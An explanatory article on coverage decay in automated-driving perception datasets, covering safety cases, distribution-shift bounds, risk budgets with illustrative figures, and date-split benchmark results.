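# How datasets for automated driving go out of date when the world changes

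## What dataset coverage means and why it depends on the date

An automated vehicle's perception system is the software that identifies what is around the vehicle, using data from cameras and other sensors. It learns to do this from recorded examples. Engineers drive cars fitted with sensors through the streets, annotators mark the objects in the recordings, and a training program adjusts a deep neural network (a mathematical function with many tunable numbers) until its output matches the marks. One common result is an object detector, which draws a box around each object in an image and labels it with a class from a fixed list, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. The streets keep changing after the recordings are made.

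A manufacturer may have recorded its data and settled its class list before electric scooters (e-scooters) came to the city where its vehicles drive. An e-scooter rider stands upright and has roughly the outline of a person on foot, but moves at about the speed of a bicycle. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that many detection datasets contain no e-scooters, and that a network would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. That label correctly identifies a person, but any software that uses it to predict the rider's path will expect walking pace.

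### What the data are for

Developers divide their recordings into training, validation and test sets. They train the network on the first, use the second to compare versions and choose settings, and hold back the third until the end to estimate how the finished network will do on images it has never processed. That estimate depends on the training data, the test data and whatever the vehicle later meets on the road all being independent samples from the same probability distribution, as Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*.

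Most of the practical precautions aim to keep the test data independent of the training data. Consecutive video frames are near-duplicates, so Willers and colleagues want developers to keep them in the same set. They also suggest recording test data on different days and in different places from the training data. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, assigns each city to a single set. These precautions catch a network that has only memorised the streets in its training data. They don't catch a network trained without e-scooters, because a test set recorded in another city in the same summer lacks whatever the training set lacks, and the network still scores high. A frozen test set, one that nobody updates after approval, will give the same network the same high score ten years later.

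### The operational design domain, and how much of it the data cover

An automated driving system is approved only for its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of road, weather, speed and traffic conditions in which it is designed to work. An ODD might read "city streets, daylight, no snow, up to 50 km/h". After the e-scooters arrive, that description still fits the street, so the vehicle is within its ODD even though its data doesn't cover e-scooters.

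Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the operational design domain (ODD) and the part of it that the network has adequately learned as overlapping regions. In the rest of the ODD, the vehicle is allowed to drive but its training is no guide. Coverage concerns the size of this gap. It is the degree to which a dataset contains the objects, conditions and situations that the system will meet in its ODD, judged at a stated date. Coverage decay is the loss of coverage because the world changed while the dataset stayed the same.

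Engineers have not agreed on how to quantify coverage, and the proposed metrics differ in whether they would reflect the arrival of e-scooters. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on trajectory planners, describes two metrics by de Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the ODD a set of recorded scenarios covers. The arrival of e-scooters would not change this figure if the ODD description stayed the same. The other measures how much of the driving data fits a catalogue of scenario categories. This figure could fall if engineers collected new data with many scooter riders in it.

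Aviation has a more developed version of the problem. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, split coverage into completeness (do the data include the relevant combinations of conditions?) and representativeness (does each condition turn up as often as it should?). The European aviation regulator wants evidence of both and, they note, does not specify how to quantify either. For representativeness they propose comparing the distribution *Q* in the dataset with a target distribution *P*, one parameter at a time, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

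D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when the two match and grows as they become more different. Where real-world data exist, *P* comes from them, so the target also depends on when those data were collected.

When a new kind of road user appears, *P(x)* is positive and *Q(x)* is zero, so the sum is infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving every empty category a floor probability of one in a million. Suppose e-scooter riders come to make up 1% of road users and every other share shrinks in proportion. With natural logarithms, the divergence is then about 0.08, within the 0.05 to 0.15 band that they label "good", so a dataset with no e-scooters could pass. Their bands are rules of thumb for aircraft systems, and they pair this check with a separate one for completeness. The completeness check ought to detect the omission, but only after somebody has added e-scooters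 to the list of things to check for.

### How a dataset becomes safety evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Safety cases were once only good practice, but the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

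*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, shows where the data come in. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work down to a requirement on the network. One of the guidance's examples is that the component shall identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. From that they derive requirements on the data, which have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they write down what they are assuming about the operating environment. Then they build separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification. (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) takes a pedestrian emergency-braking system through the method, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence in all.)

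The verification result then supports a claim about "any person", but the engineers measured only the persons in the dataset. The claim therefore assumes that the dataset resembles the street. "People here are on foot, on bicycles or in wheelchairs" may have been a good assumption when it was written down, but it becomes false once people there start travelling in other ways, even if nobody has changed the document.

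Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, think the problem is in the definition of a safety case. The American standard UL 4600 took its wording from a British defence standard, and both tie the safety case to a "given" environment. Koopman and Widen would remove that phrase because an environment cannot be assumed to be fully characterised or to stay unchanged. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, lists unexpected vehicle types among the reasons. A smaller change would be to keep the phrase but add a date, so that the safety case covers the environment as it was in a particular month and has to be renewed repeatedly. Hodge and colleagues ask for something similar, a safety case with evidence that the system will continue to operate safely and a running system that logs violations of its requirements.

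### From limitation to hazard

In the e-scooter example, the camera works and the code runs as written. Carmakers deal with broken parts and software bugs under the standard ISO 26262. A different standard, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that has no fault. ISO 21448 describes a chain of cause and effect that fits the e-scooter example well.

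The chain starts with a limitation in the specification or the technical performance, which the standard calls a "functional insufficiency". The detector has both kinds. Its class list omits e-scooters (ISO's example is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification), and the network has not learned to distinguish a rider from a walker. These limitations can cause harm only when a triggering condition, a specific feature of a driving scenario, sets them off. Here, the condition is a rider approaching a junction where the vehicle is about to turn. The detector wrongly outputs "pedestrian", and the prediction puts the rider several metres short of where the rider will be. The vehicle then turns across the rider's path, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, including whether the rider can brake.

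A wrong output does not always make the vehicle behave wrongly. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that orders them to stop, the vehicle still stops as it should. Likewise, misclassifying someone as a pedestrian is harmless wherever the vehicle would have given way to anybody.

Note when each link came into being. The network could not recognise e-scooters on the day of approval either; there just weren't any. What arrived afterwards was the trigger. ISO allows for a "potential" functional insufficiency, one that nobody has yet shown to contribute to hazardous behaviour, but to write this one down at approval an analyst would have had to imagine the e-scooter first. (The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after release.)

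### Where the concern comes from

Willers and three fellow engineers at the supplier Bosch gave an early statement of the problem for driving perception in a 2020 paper. They listed nine "safety concerns" about deep learning, the second of which, SC-2, is "distributional shift over time". Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the data used to develop a model and those of the data it receives in use. They argued that even a "perfect" algorithm would face inputs whose distribution changes over the years, for example because new vehicles look different. They treated this separately from SC-1, the concern that the development data approximated the world poorly from the start. To address the shift, they proposed collecting novel inputs from the fleet, retraining and validating offline, and sending out a new network.

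Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch and including two of the same authors, reworked the nine concerns into fourteen and split distribution shift by its source. They attribute change in the world over time, including fashion and new technologies, to the open environment in which the vehicle drives. They attribute "domain mismatch", which covers different cameras, different image processing, synthetic images and recordings from other regions, to data preparation. The split is useful but not quite clean, because their list of shifts over time also includes the ageing of sensors and the seasons. A developer who recorded only in summer could have predicted that winter would look different.

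Both papers are arguments by experienced engineers, and neither measures how fast coverage decays or how much the decay affects safety. Even so, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends SOTIF to AI components, has a subclause on dataset maintenance.

### Telling decay from its look-alikes

Three other problems look much like coverage decay in the vehicle's input data. First, the dataset may have had a gap from the start. Koopman and Widen describe training data with too few people in yellow clothing, so that the network fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow, perhaps even as a person. Second, the vehicle may have moved. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom. Third, the sensor may have aged. Hodge and colleagues count degrading sensor mounts as a cause of shifted inputs, and *Safety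 Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) puts sensor hardware defects in the same statistical category as snow and fog. Input statistics alone will not distinguish these cases, because in all of them the input does not resemble the training data.

We can separate them with a thought experiment, by asking whether the vehicle, exactly as it is now, would have passed on the day of approval at the place where it later failed.

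The e-scooter failure is decay, because the system would have handled the street as it was on approval day, when it had no e-scooters. The other three failures are not decay. The network would have failed on the worker in yellow on approval day too, the American car would have struggled on that British road on any date, and the worn camera mount would shake just as badly on the old street as on the new one.

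"Passed" here must mean meeting the safety target on real streets, which doesn't require handling every encounter correctly. A good score on the test set is not enough, since the test set may share the dataset's gap. Suppose a vehicle mishandles one in a thousand encounters with cargo bikes. How often it fails then depends on the exposure rate, the number of such encounters per kilometre driven. At one encounter per 10,000 km, the vehicle fails once in ten million kilometres, and at one per 100 km, it fails once in a hundred thousand. The same flaw might therefore be tolerable at approval but intolerable five years later because cargo bikes have become more common, and this also counts as decay.

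Nobody can literally run the experiment, but old recordings from the same street help, as do the dates on which a vehicle model went on sale or a sign went up. Identifying the cause is worth the trouble because the remedies differ. A mechanic can fix a worn mount, while the imported car calls for a tighter operational design domain (ODD) or local data. If the gap was there from the start, the original collection plan was at fault. If the dataset's coverage decayed, the plan may have been fine, and a better one would not have helped.

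### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| New object | E-scooters arrive in a city | A type of road user that the data lack |
| New appearance | A carmaker sells a van with an unfamiliar shape | A known class looks different |
| New behaviour | Pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake, and step out sooner | Known road users move differently |
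| New frequency | Cargo bikes go from rare to common | The mix of road users; each one looks as before |
| New meaning | The law gives an unchanged road a new speed limit | The right answer for the same input |

(The pedestrians are a supposition, not a documented case.)

Some of these changes have names in statistics. With *x* as the input and *y* as the correct label, Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in the inputs, *p(x)*, while the correct label for a given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. New appearance is roughly a covariate shift. New frequency is a label shift, in which the labels, *p(y)*, change but the appearance of each class, *p(x|y)*, does not. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as a label shift. New behaviour fits these categories less well, because each image may look ordinary and only the sequence is strange, so a test set of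 still photographs could miss it completely.

The rows also overlap. E-scooters are a new kind of object at first, become more frequent once rental companies put thousands on the street, and introduce new behaviour if riders move between road and pavement.

New meaning, or concept shift, differs from the other four cases because *p(y|x)* changes while *p(x)* stays the same. In the other cases, the old recordings remain correct as far as they go, and the developer only needs to add to them. But when a law changes the speed limit on a road that looks the same as before, the old label becomes wrong, and a network that has learned it well will confidently predict the wrong limit. Besides adding new data, someone has to find the old labels and correct or remove them.

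## How coverage is lost: a model of the process

One short formula fits most of these changes. Let P_0 be the probability distribution of the scenes that a vehicle meets on the day of approval, where a scene is an image together with its correct label. At some later time *t*, most scenes still come from P_0, but a share e_t of them contains something new, such as an e-scooter. If Q is the distribution of the new scenes, the world at time *t* is a mixture:

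P_t = (1 − e_t) P_0 + e_t Q

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, uses the same construction. It treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as different hospitals or cameras, whose weights can differ between training and testing. It calls the problem domain generalization if the test domains are missing from the training data, and subpopulation shift if every test domain is in the training data and only the proportions change. E-scooters arriving in a city are close to domain generalization, while cargo bikes going from rare to common are a subpopulation shift. The paper notes that some cases fall in between, because a domain may be present in training at a very low frequency. A dataset with three e-scooters in it would be an example.

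### What happens to the error rate

Suppose the network gets a fraction R_0 of the old scenes wrong and a fraction R_Q of the new ones. A randomly chosen scene at time *t* is old with probability 1 − e_t and new with probability e_t, so the overall error rate is a weighted average:

R_t = (1 − e_t) R_0 + e_t R_Q

Subtracting R_0 from both sides gives R_t − R_0 = e_t (R_Q − R_0). The rise in error is the share of new scenes times the extra error on them.

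If a network is wrong on 2% of old scenes and 60% of new ones, and the new ones make up 1% of the total, its average error rate rises from 2% to about 2.6% (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60%). An engineer who looks only at the average could easily attribute the rise to a month of wet weather, but scoring the new e-scooter scenes separately would show an error rate thirty times that of the old scenes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy in the same way, into a part for situations with enough training examples and a part for situations with too few. The paper covers gaps that exist from the start, but the same algebra applies to gaps that open later.

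The small rise doesn't show up at all on a frozen test set. All the set's images come from P_0, so the expected score is R_0 whatever the value of e_t. Adding more images from P_0 reduces the standard error of the measured rate, from about 0.14 percentage points with 10,000 images to about 0.014 with a million, but the result is still an estimate of the outdated R_0. Abrecht and colleagues point out that when test data don't match the target domain, the estimate of field performance is inaccurate, and nobody finds out unless they explicitly analyse how the network behaves on the population it now encounters.

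The formula simplifies in a few ways. It reduces the share of all old scenes evenly, whereas a new speed limit replaces particular old scenes with identical-looking ones that have a different correct answer. It also assumes that the rest of the street stays the same, though cyclists may start swerving around e-scooters parked in the bike lane. Finally, there is usually more than one change at a time. Each adds a term to the sum, and changes that are too small to notice individually can have a noticeable effect together. Ten novelties with a share of 0.2% each and an error rate of 60% would raise the average error rate from 2% to nearly 3.2%.

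### A general bound, and why it is hard to use

A more general result does not need the mixture assumption. The total variation distance between two distributions, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the loss (the penalty for each output) always lies between 0 and 1, then

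|R_t − R_0| ≤ d_TV(P_t, P_0)

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, uses this inequality in a form that allows any upper limit on the loss. The proof is short, and *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) contains a version of it. For a loss between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ everywhere lowers both averages by the same amount, so their difference stays the same, but the loss now lies within ½ of zero. The averages therefore differ by at most half the total absolute difference between the two distributions, and that half is the total variation distance.

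The mixture's distance from P_0 is e_t times the distance between Q and P_0, so it cannot exceed e_t. With a 1% share of new scenes, the error in the example could not have risen above 3%, however badly the network did on them.

The distance has to be between the joint distributions of images and labels, because a change of law can alter the labels without altering the images. Suppose 1% of scenes show a road whose speed limit has changed while its appearance has not. The distance between the old and new image distributions is zero. But a network that gave the old limit correctly 98% of the time is now wrong at least 98% of the time on those scenes, and the average error rises to about 2.96%, almost the maximum. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) give a bound with separate terms for the change in inputs and the change in labels. They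 focus on the inputs because they expect the labelling difference to be small in practice. That may be fair for spam filters and product reviews, but a change in traffic law can make the difference large overnight.

To compute the bound at approval, a manufacturer would need to know Q, which consists of things that haven't arrived yet. Even later, with plenty of new recordings, the distance is very hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, no two camera frames are identical pixel for pixel, so a naive comparison of two sets of recordings finds no overlap and returns the maximum distance of 1, even if both sets come from the same street on the same afternoon. Describing the scenes in more detail cannot reduce the true distance either. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) proves that adding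 variables never reduces total variation distance.

Ben-David and colleagues propose a substitute, the H-divergence, which measures only the differences that a chosen family of classifiers can detect. To estimate it, an engineer trains a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence. This method needs no labels, but it detects rare novelties poorly. If 1% of new frames contain an e-scooter and everything else is unchanged, even a classifier that spots every e-scooter is right only 50.5% of the time on equal numbers of old and new frames, against 50% for guessing. In practice, other things would change too, and the classifier would probably separate the two sets by the weather.

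The bound that uses this substitute also includes the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the old and new worlds, which an engineer can't work out without labelled examples from the new one. The problem is worse for an entirely new object, because *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls the label-change term in an existing bound of this type "inherently non-estimable" when inputs fall outside everything in the training distribution.

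Bounds of this kind are also pessimistic because they cover the worst possible outcome of a drift, as *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) observes. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) argues that real shifts are not worst cases, because nobody picks the new data to defeat a particular model. So the theory shows that a small change in the world can only cause a small change in average error, but the manufacturer can't use it to calculate a number for a safety case.

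### How a small share can use up the risk budget

A small change in average error can mean a large change in danger. Abrecht and colleagues give the usual safety definition of risk as exposure times severity, but average error reflects neither how often a mistake could hurt someone nor how badly. The following example calculates risk per kilometre, using figures invented for illustration.

A manufacturer accepts at most 1e-8 crashes per km (one per 100 million km), and known causes already account for half of that, 5e-9. A new kind of road user then appears. One in 10,000 encounters between it and an automated vehicle becomes a conflict, meaning that they will collide unless the vehicle reacts properly. The vehicle fails to do so in one conflict out of ten, so each encounter has a crash probability of 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1e-5.

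The exposure rate is 1e-5 encounters per km at approval, or one every 100,000 km, and doubles every six months. At first, the new road user adds 1e-5 × 1e-5 = 1e-10 crashes per km. This is 1% of the budget, and any reasonable assessor would accept it.

| Years after approval | Encounters per km | Crashes per km from the new road user | Total crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e-5 | 1e-10 | 5.1e-9 |
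| 1 | 4e-5 | 4e-10 | 5.4e-9 |
| 2 | 1.6e-4 | 1.6e-9 | 6.6e-9 |
| 2.8 | 5e-4 | 5e-9 | 1e-8 |
| 4 | 2.6e-3 | 2.6e-8 | 3.1e-8 |

The budget runs out when exposure reaches 5e-4 per km, or one encounter every 2,000 km. That is fifty times the starting rate, or about 5.6 doublings, which takes 2.8 years at one doubling every six months. The total looks reassuring for most of that time because a third of the budget is still free after two years, but that third is used up in less than another year.

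The average error rate has barely changed when the budget runs out. Suppose that each encounter keeps the new road user in view for 50 m of driving. The new scenes then make up 5e-4 per km × 0.05 km = 0.0025% of the distance driven. With the same error rates as before (2% on old scenes, 60% on new ones), the average error has risen from 2% to 2.0015%, which is too small a change for any test on randomly sampled frames to detect. How soon a fleet's operator would notice by other means depends on how far the fleet drives and what its monitors record.

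A budget of 1e-8 per km makes sense only for the most severe crashes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the 2024 US rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 7.5e-9 per km. Recorded crashes of all severities are more than a hundred times as frequent, so a budget for those would be far larger and easier to check against experience.

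### Why old kilometres lose weight

Manufacturers often cite the distance their vehicles have driven without serious harm. If the chance of a crash on each kilometre is *p*, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after *n* kilometres without a crash, one can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used this reasoning to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

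The calculation treats *p* as a constant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this requires an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) similarly assumes that each decision the software faces comes from "a stable operational profile". This is a strong assumption over 12.5 years. In the worked example, changes to the street exceeded the budget in less than a quarter of that time.

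By the rule of three, a budget of 1e-8 requires 300 million km without a crash. If the fleet drove that distance while the new road user was still at its starting frequency, the record would include about 3,000 encounters with it but, on average, only 0.3 conflicts. Even if the vehicle failed in one conflict out of ten, there would be a 97% chance of no crash with the new road user, so the record would probably not reveal this weakness. At the exposure rate at which the budget runs out, the same distance would include about 15 such conflicts.

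So the old kilometres lose weight unevenly. They are still good evidence about things they contain plenty of, such as trucks and traffic lights, provided those haven't changed, but they are nearly useless as evidence about e-scooters. A single discount on the whole mileage ignores these differences, but it is easy to apply. It also limits how much evidence a fleet can accumulate. Suppose an assessor halves the weight of a kilometre every two years (an arbitrary figure) and the fleet drives 50 million km a year. The discounted total can then never exceed about 144 million km, so the rule of three can never support a claim better than 2e-8 per km, which is twice the budget.

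Zhao and colleagues have a more careful way to carry evidence across a change. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few prior beliefs that they can defend, and then calculate the lowest confidence compatible with those beliefs and the driving record. In one example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles in City A without a death, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The company then moves the vehicle to City B. How many more miles it needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

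- if certain, none;
- if 99% sure, about 19 million;
- if 80% sure, about 170 million.

The last figure is more than City A needed in the first place. Zhao and colleagues explain that the strong initial belief was about City A, while the belief about City B is only the weaker one that it is probably no worse than A. An even longer perfect record in A can eventually make matters harder, because it suggests that A may have been exceptionally safe, in which case B could be worse.

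The same mathematics applies if City B is City A five years later, although Zhao and colleagues discuss other climates, regions and seasons rather than the passage of years. The result then depends on whether an assessor can defend the belief that today's street is no worse than the old one. That belief is hard to defend when the street has gained a type of road user that the network never trained on. In this example, if confidence in that belief drops to 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero, however many miles were driven in the old conditions.

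Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to one city in winter and then in summer. They object to either reusing old evidence in full or throwing it all away. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. They had reason to think this change was for the better, with adverse scenarios falling from 14% of the total to 9%. After a change that makes the street harder, the old scenarios would presumably provide even less evidence.

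Estimates of what a dataset lacks have the same weakness. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet recorded. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a manufacturer has recorded 100,000 road users, and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 0.04%. Pal and colleagues extend this to kinds with too few examples. They found that about 95% of the probability in data from wearable motion sensors belonged to situations with fewer than five examples, once they had divided the situations finely enough. (The answer depends heavily on how finely one divides.)

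The estimate assumes that the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. When e-scooters arrive, neither the 40 nor the 100,000 changes, so the estimate stays at 0.04%, but it covers only what the recordings missed in the world before e-scooters. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a check before deployment and monitoring for distribution shift afterwards.

Even in a fixed world, the search for unknown hazards may never end. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there is a long tail of rare triggering events, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company can afford. Each discovery in a fixed world still leaves fewer hazards to find, but a changing world also adds new ones, and if they appear faster than engineers find them, the number left to find grows.

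### When the network copes with the new object

Coverage can decay without making driving less safe, because neural networks generalise. A network may recognise an unfamiliar van perfectly well because the van has wheels, windows and a number plate. If so, R_Q is close to R_0 and the average error barely changes. R_Q could even be lower than R_0. For example, freshly painted lane markings are new to the dataset but probably easier to follow than the worn ones.

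Koh and colleagues list several shifts that caused no drop in performance, including a change of location for object recognition in the driving dataset BDD100K. This result doesn't show that driving data are generally safe from shift. Nor can the ten datasets in their main benchmark be used to estimate how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets where performance fell substantially. They also caution that robustness to one type of shift need not carry over to another. A network that still performs well in a new city may therefore do worse when it is used on a new vehicle.

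Abrecht and colleagues accept that a network may get an unfamiliar input right, but add that a steady supply of unfamiliar inputs makes mistakes more likely. Measuring R_Q requires samples of Q, and there are none at approval. The claim that the network will generalise is therefore a prediction, which someone has to test once the new object has arrived.

In the risk example, the budget lasts 2.8 years if the system fails in one in ten conflicts with the new road user. It would last 1.2 years if the system failed in every conflict, and 7.8 years if it failed in only one in 10,000. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore adds less than seven years, because exposure grows exponentially. After 7.8 years of such growth, the vehicle would meet one of these road users every 2 km. Their numbers may well level off before that, in which case the budget would not run out. Generalisation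 does protect the system, but how long it does so depends at least as much on how common the new object becomes as on how well the system generalises.

### Sudden, gradual, seasonal and reversible change

The worked example assumes steady doubling. Other patterns of change give the error curve a different shape, but the score on a frozen test set stays constant in every case.

Gradual change is typical of new products. Sales start slowly, speed up and level off, and e_t and R_t follow the same S-shaped curve. The doubling in the example corresponds to the early part of that curve. Whether the budget holds depends on where the curve levels off. If exposure settles at 4e-4 encounters per km, the total stops at 9e-9 and the budget holds indefinitely, but if exposure settles at 6e-4, the total permanently exceeds the budget. Nobody can tell from the fleet's own figures which will happen while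 the curve is still steep.

A sudden change produces a step in the curve, as when a rental company puts thousands of e-scooters on the street in one week or a new speed limit takes effect at midnight. If exposure in the example had jumped from 1e-5 to 1e-3 per km, the total would have risen immediately from 5.1e-9 to 1.5e-8, and the developer would not have had 2.8 years to react. A law has a published starting date, so a developer can relabel old data before the step occurs. A rental launch may give no warning before the scooters appear.

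Seasonal change makes the curve rise and fall every year. A manufacturer can plan for winter, but seasons also interact with newer changes such as e-scooters, which people ride mostly in good weather. Suppose the exposure rate in the example is 1e-3 per km for three months and zero for the other nine. The yearly average is 2.5e-4, half the level at which the budget runs out, but during the three months the vehicle crashes at 1.5 times the permitted rate. Whether it meets its target depends on the period over which the budget applies, so the manufacturer should specify that period in the safety case.

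When a change is reversible, the error rises and then falls back. Face masks, for example, became common and then mostly disappeared. If the world returns completely to P_0, the error returns to R_0 and the old data are as useful as they were at first. A developer who had replaced them with recordings of masked pedestrians would then have too little data on unmasked ones. Often the return is only partial, and the error settles above R_0.

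These patterns call for different treatment of old evidence, and Baranovski has measured the effect in two fields outside driving. The study looks at cross-validation, which chooses between models by scoring each on several slices of past data. Giving every slice equal weight lets the distant past dominate as the record grows, while using only the latest slice makes the choice noisy. In fifty years of American earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and equal weighting was slow to reflect the change. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. Using only the latest month of flights meant responding to changes that didn't last, and equal weighting did best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Reducing the weight of older slices at a rate fixed in advance was never the worst of the three options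 in either dataset.

For a lasting change such as the arrival of e-scooters, the earnings result suggests giving recent recordings more weight. For a cyclical change, a recording's relevance depends more on where in the cycle it was made than on its age. Last January's recordings are better evidence about this January than last July's, despite being six months older.

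## Controlled tests: models scored on later data and on masked faces

When a network is approved, nobody can measure how it will do on things that don't exist yet, but researchers can imitate the situation with old data. They train a model on data from before a chosen year and score it on data from later years, a design known as a date split. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an unplanned example, in which a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true number in 2013.

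### Splitting data by date

Let A be the model's score on held-back examples from the training years, which is also what it would score on a frozen test set. Let B be its score on the later years. The drop, A − B, is the loss that the frozen test set fails to reveal. But the later examples may simply be harder, in which case even a model with up-to-date training would do worse on them. To check, researchers train a second model on data from all years and score it on the same later examples. If C is that score, the drop splits into two parts:

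A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

C − B is the loss from outdated training, because newer training data would have prevented it. A − C is the change in difficulty. The split is approximate, since the second model may also do better just because it has more training data.

Yao and colleagues ran this comparison on six prediction tasks from five datasets. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where the score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

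| Task | Years covered | A: training years | B: later years, old training data | C: later years, training data from all years | C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from US school yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 | 15.1 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 3.7 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 | 7.7 |
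| Field of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 6.2 |
| Death in hospital, from diagnoses and treatments | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 | 18.1 |
| Readmission within 15 days, from the same records | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 | −4.1 |

On news headlines, for instance, the model lost 9.0 points. Outdated training explains 7.7 of those points, and harder headlines explain the other 1.3. Outdated training also explains most of the drop in four of the other tasks.

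Readmission is the exception. A model trained on patients from all years did worse on the later patients than one trained only on the earlier patients, so newer data would not have helped. Yao and colleagues present the comparison as confirming, for all six tasks, that difficulty did not cause the drops, but their own readmission figures contradict this. (Scores on that task varied by about three points between training runs, so part of the gap may be chance.)

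Retraining from a different random starting point changed the scores on later years much more than the scores on the training years. Over three runs, the standard deviation for the yearbook portraits was 1.4 points on the training years and 6.2 on the later ones. For predicting deaths in hospital, it was 0.6 and 9.0. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is a problem for anyone writing a safety case. Two networks with the same training data and almost the same score at approval may later decline by very different amounts, and the approval score can't be used to predict which will decline more.

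The yearbook model's accuracy also varied across the later years. It was trained on portraits taken before 1970 and got 79.5% of the later ones right on average, but only 63% in its worst year. Guessing would get about half right.

The table can't be used to estimate how often models go out of date, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially. They also left out sudden changes because they wanted the fall to be gradual. They tried thirteen training methods, several of them designed for shifting data, and found that none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. A developer therefore can't count on a better training method to make up for the lack of future data.

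### Is there a rate of decay?

A manufacturer would like a rule of thumb such as "one point a year", which would tell it when to collect new data. The date splits do not supply one. The satellite model lost four points within two years of its last training images. The yearbook model did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, even though it was ten years older by then. (Perhaps hairstyles had drifted back towards those it had learned, but that is a guess.)

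*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found a steadier decline in photographs of everyday things. The researchers sorted 7.8 million pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014 into eleven equal groups by date. They then chose ten subjects whose appearance had changed over those years, including computers, cameras, dresses and buses. Each of the last ten groups had 300 labelled pictures of each subject and 300 that showed none of them. A model trained on the first labelled group scored 90% on other pictures from the same period, and its accuracy fell as the pictures got later, reaching 82% on the last group.

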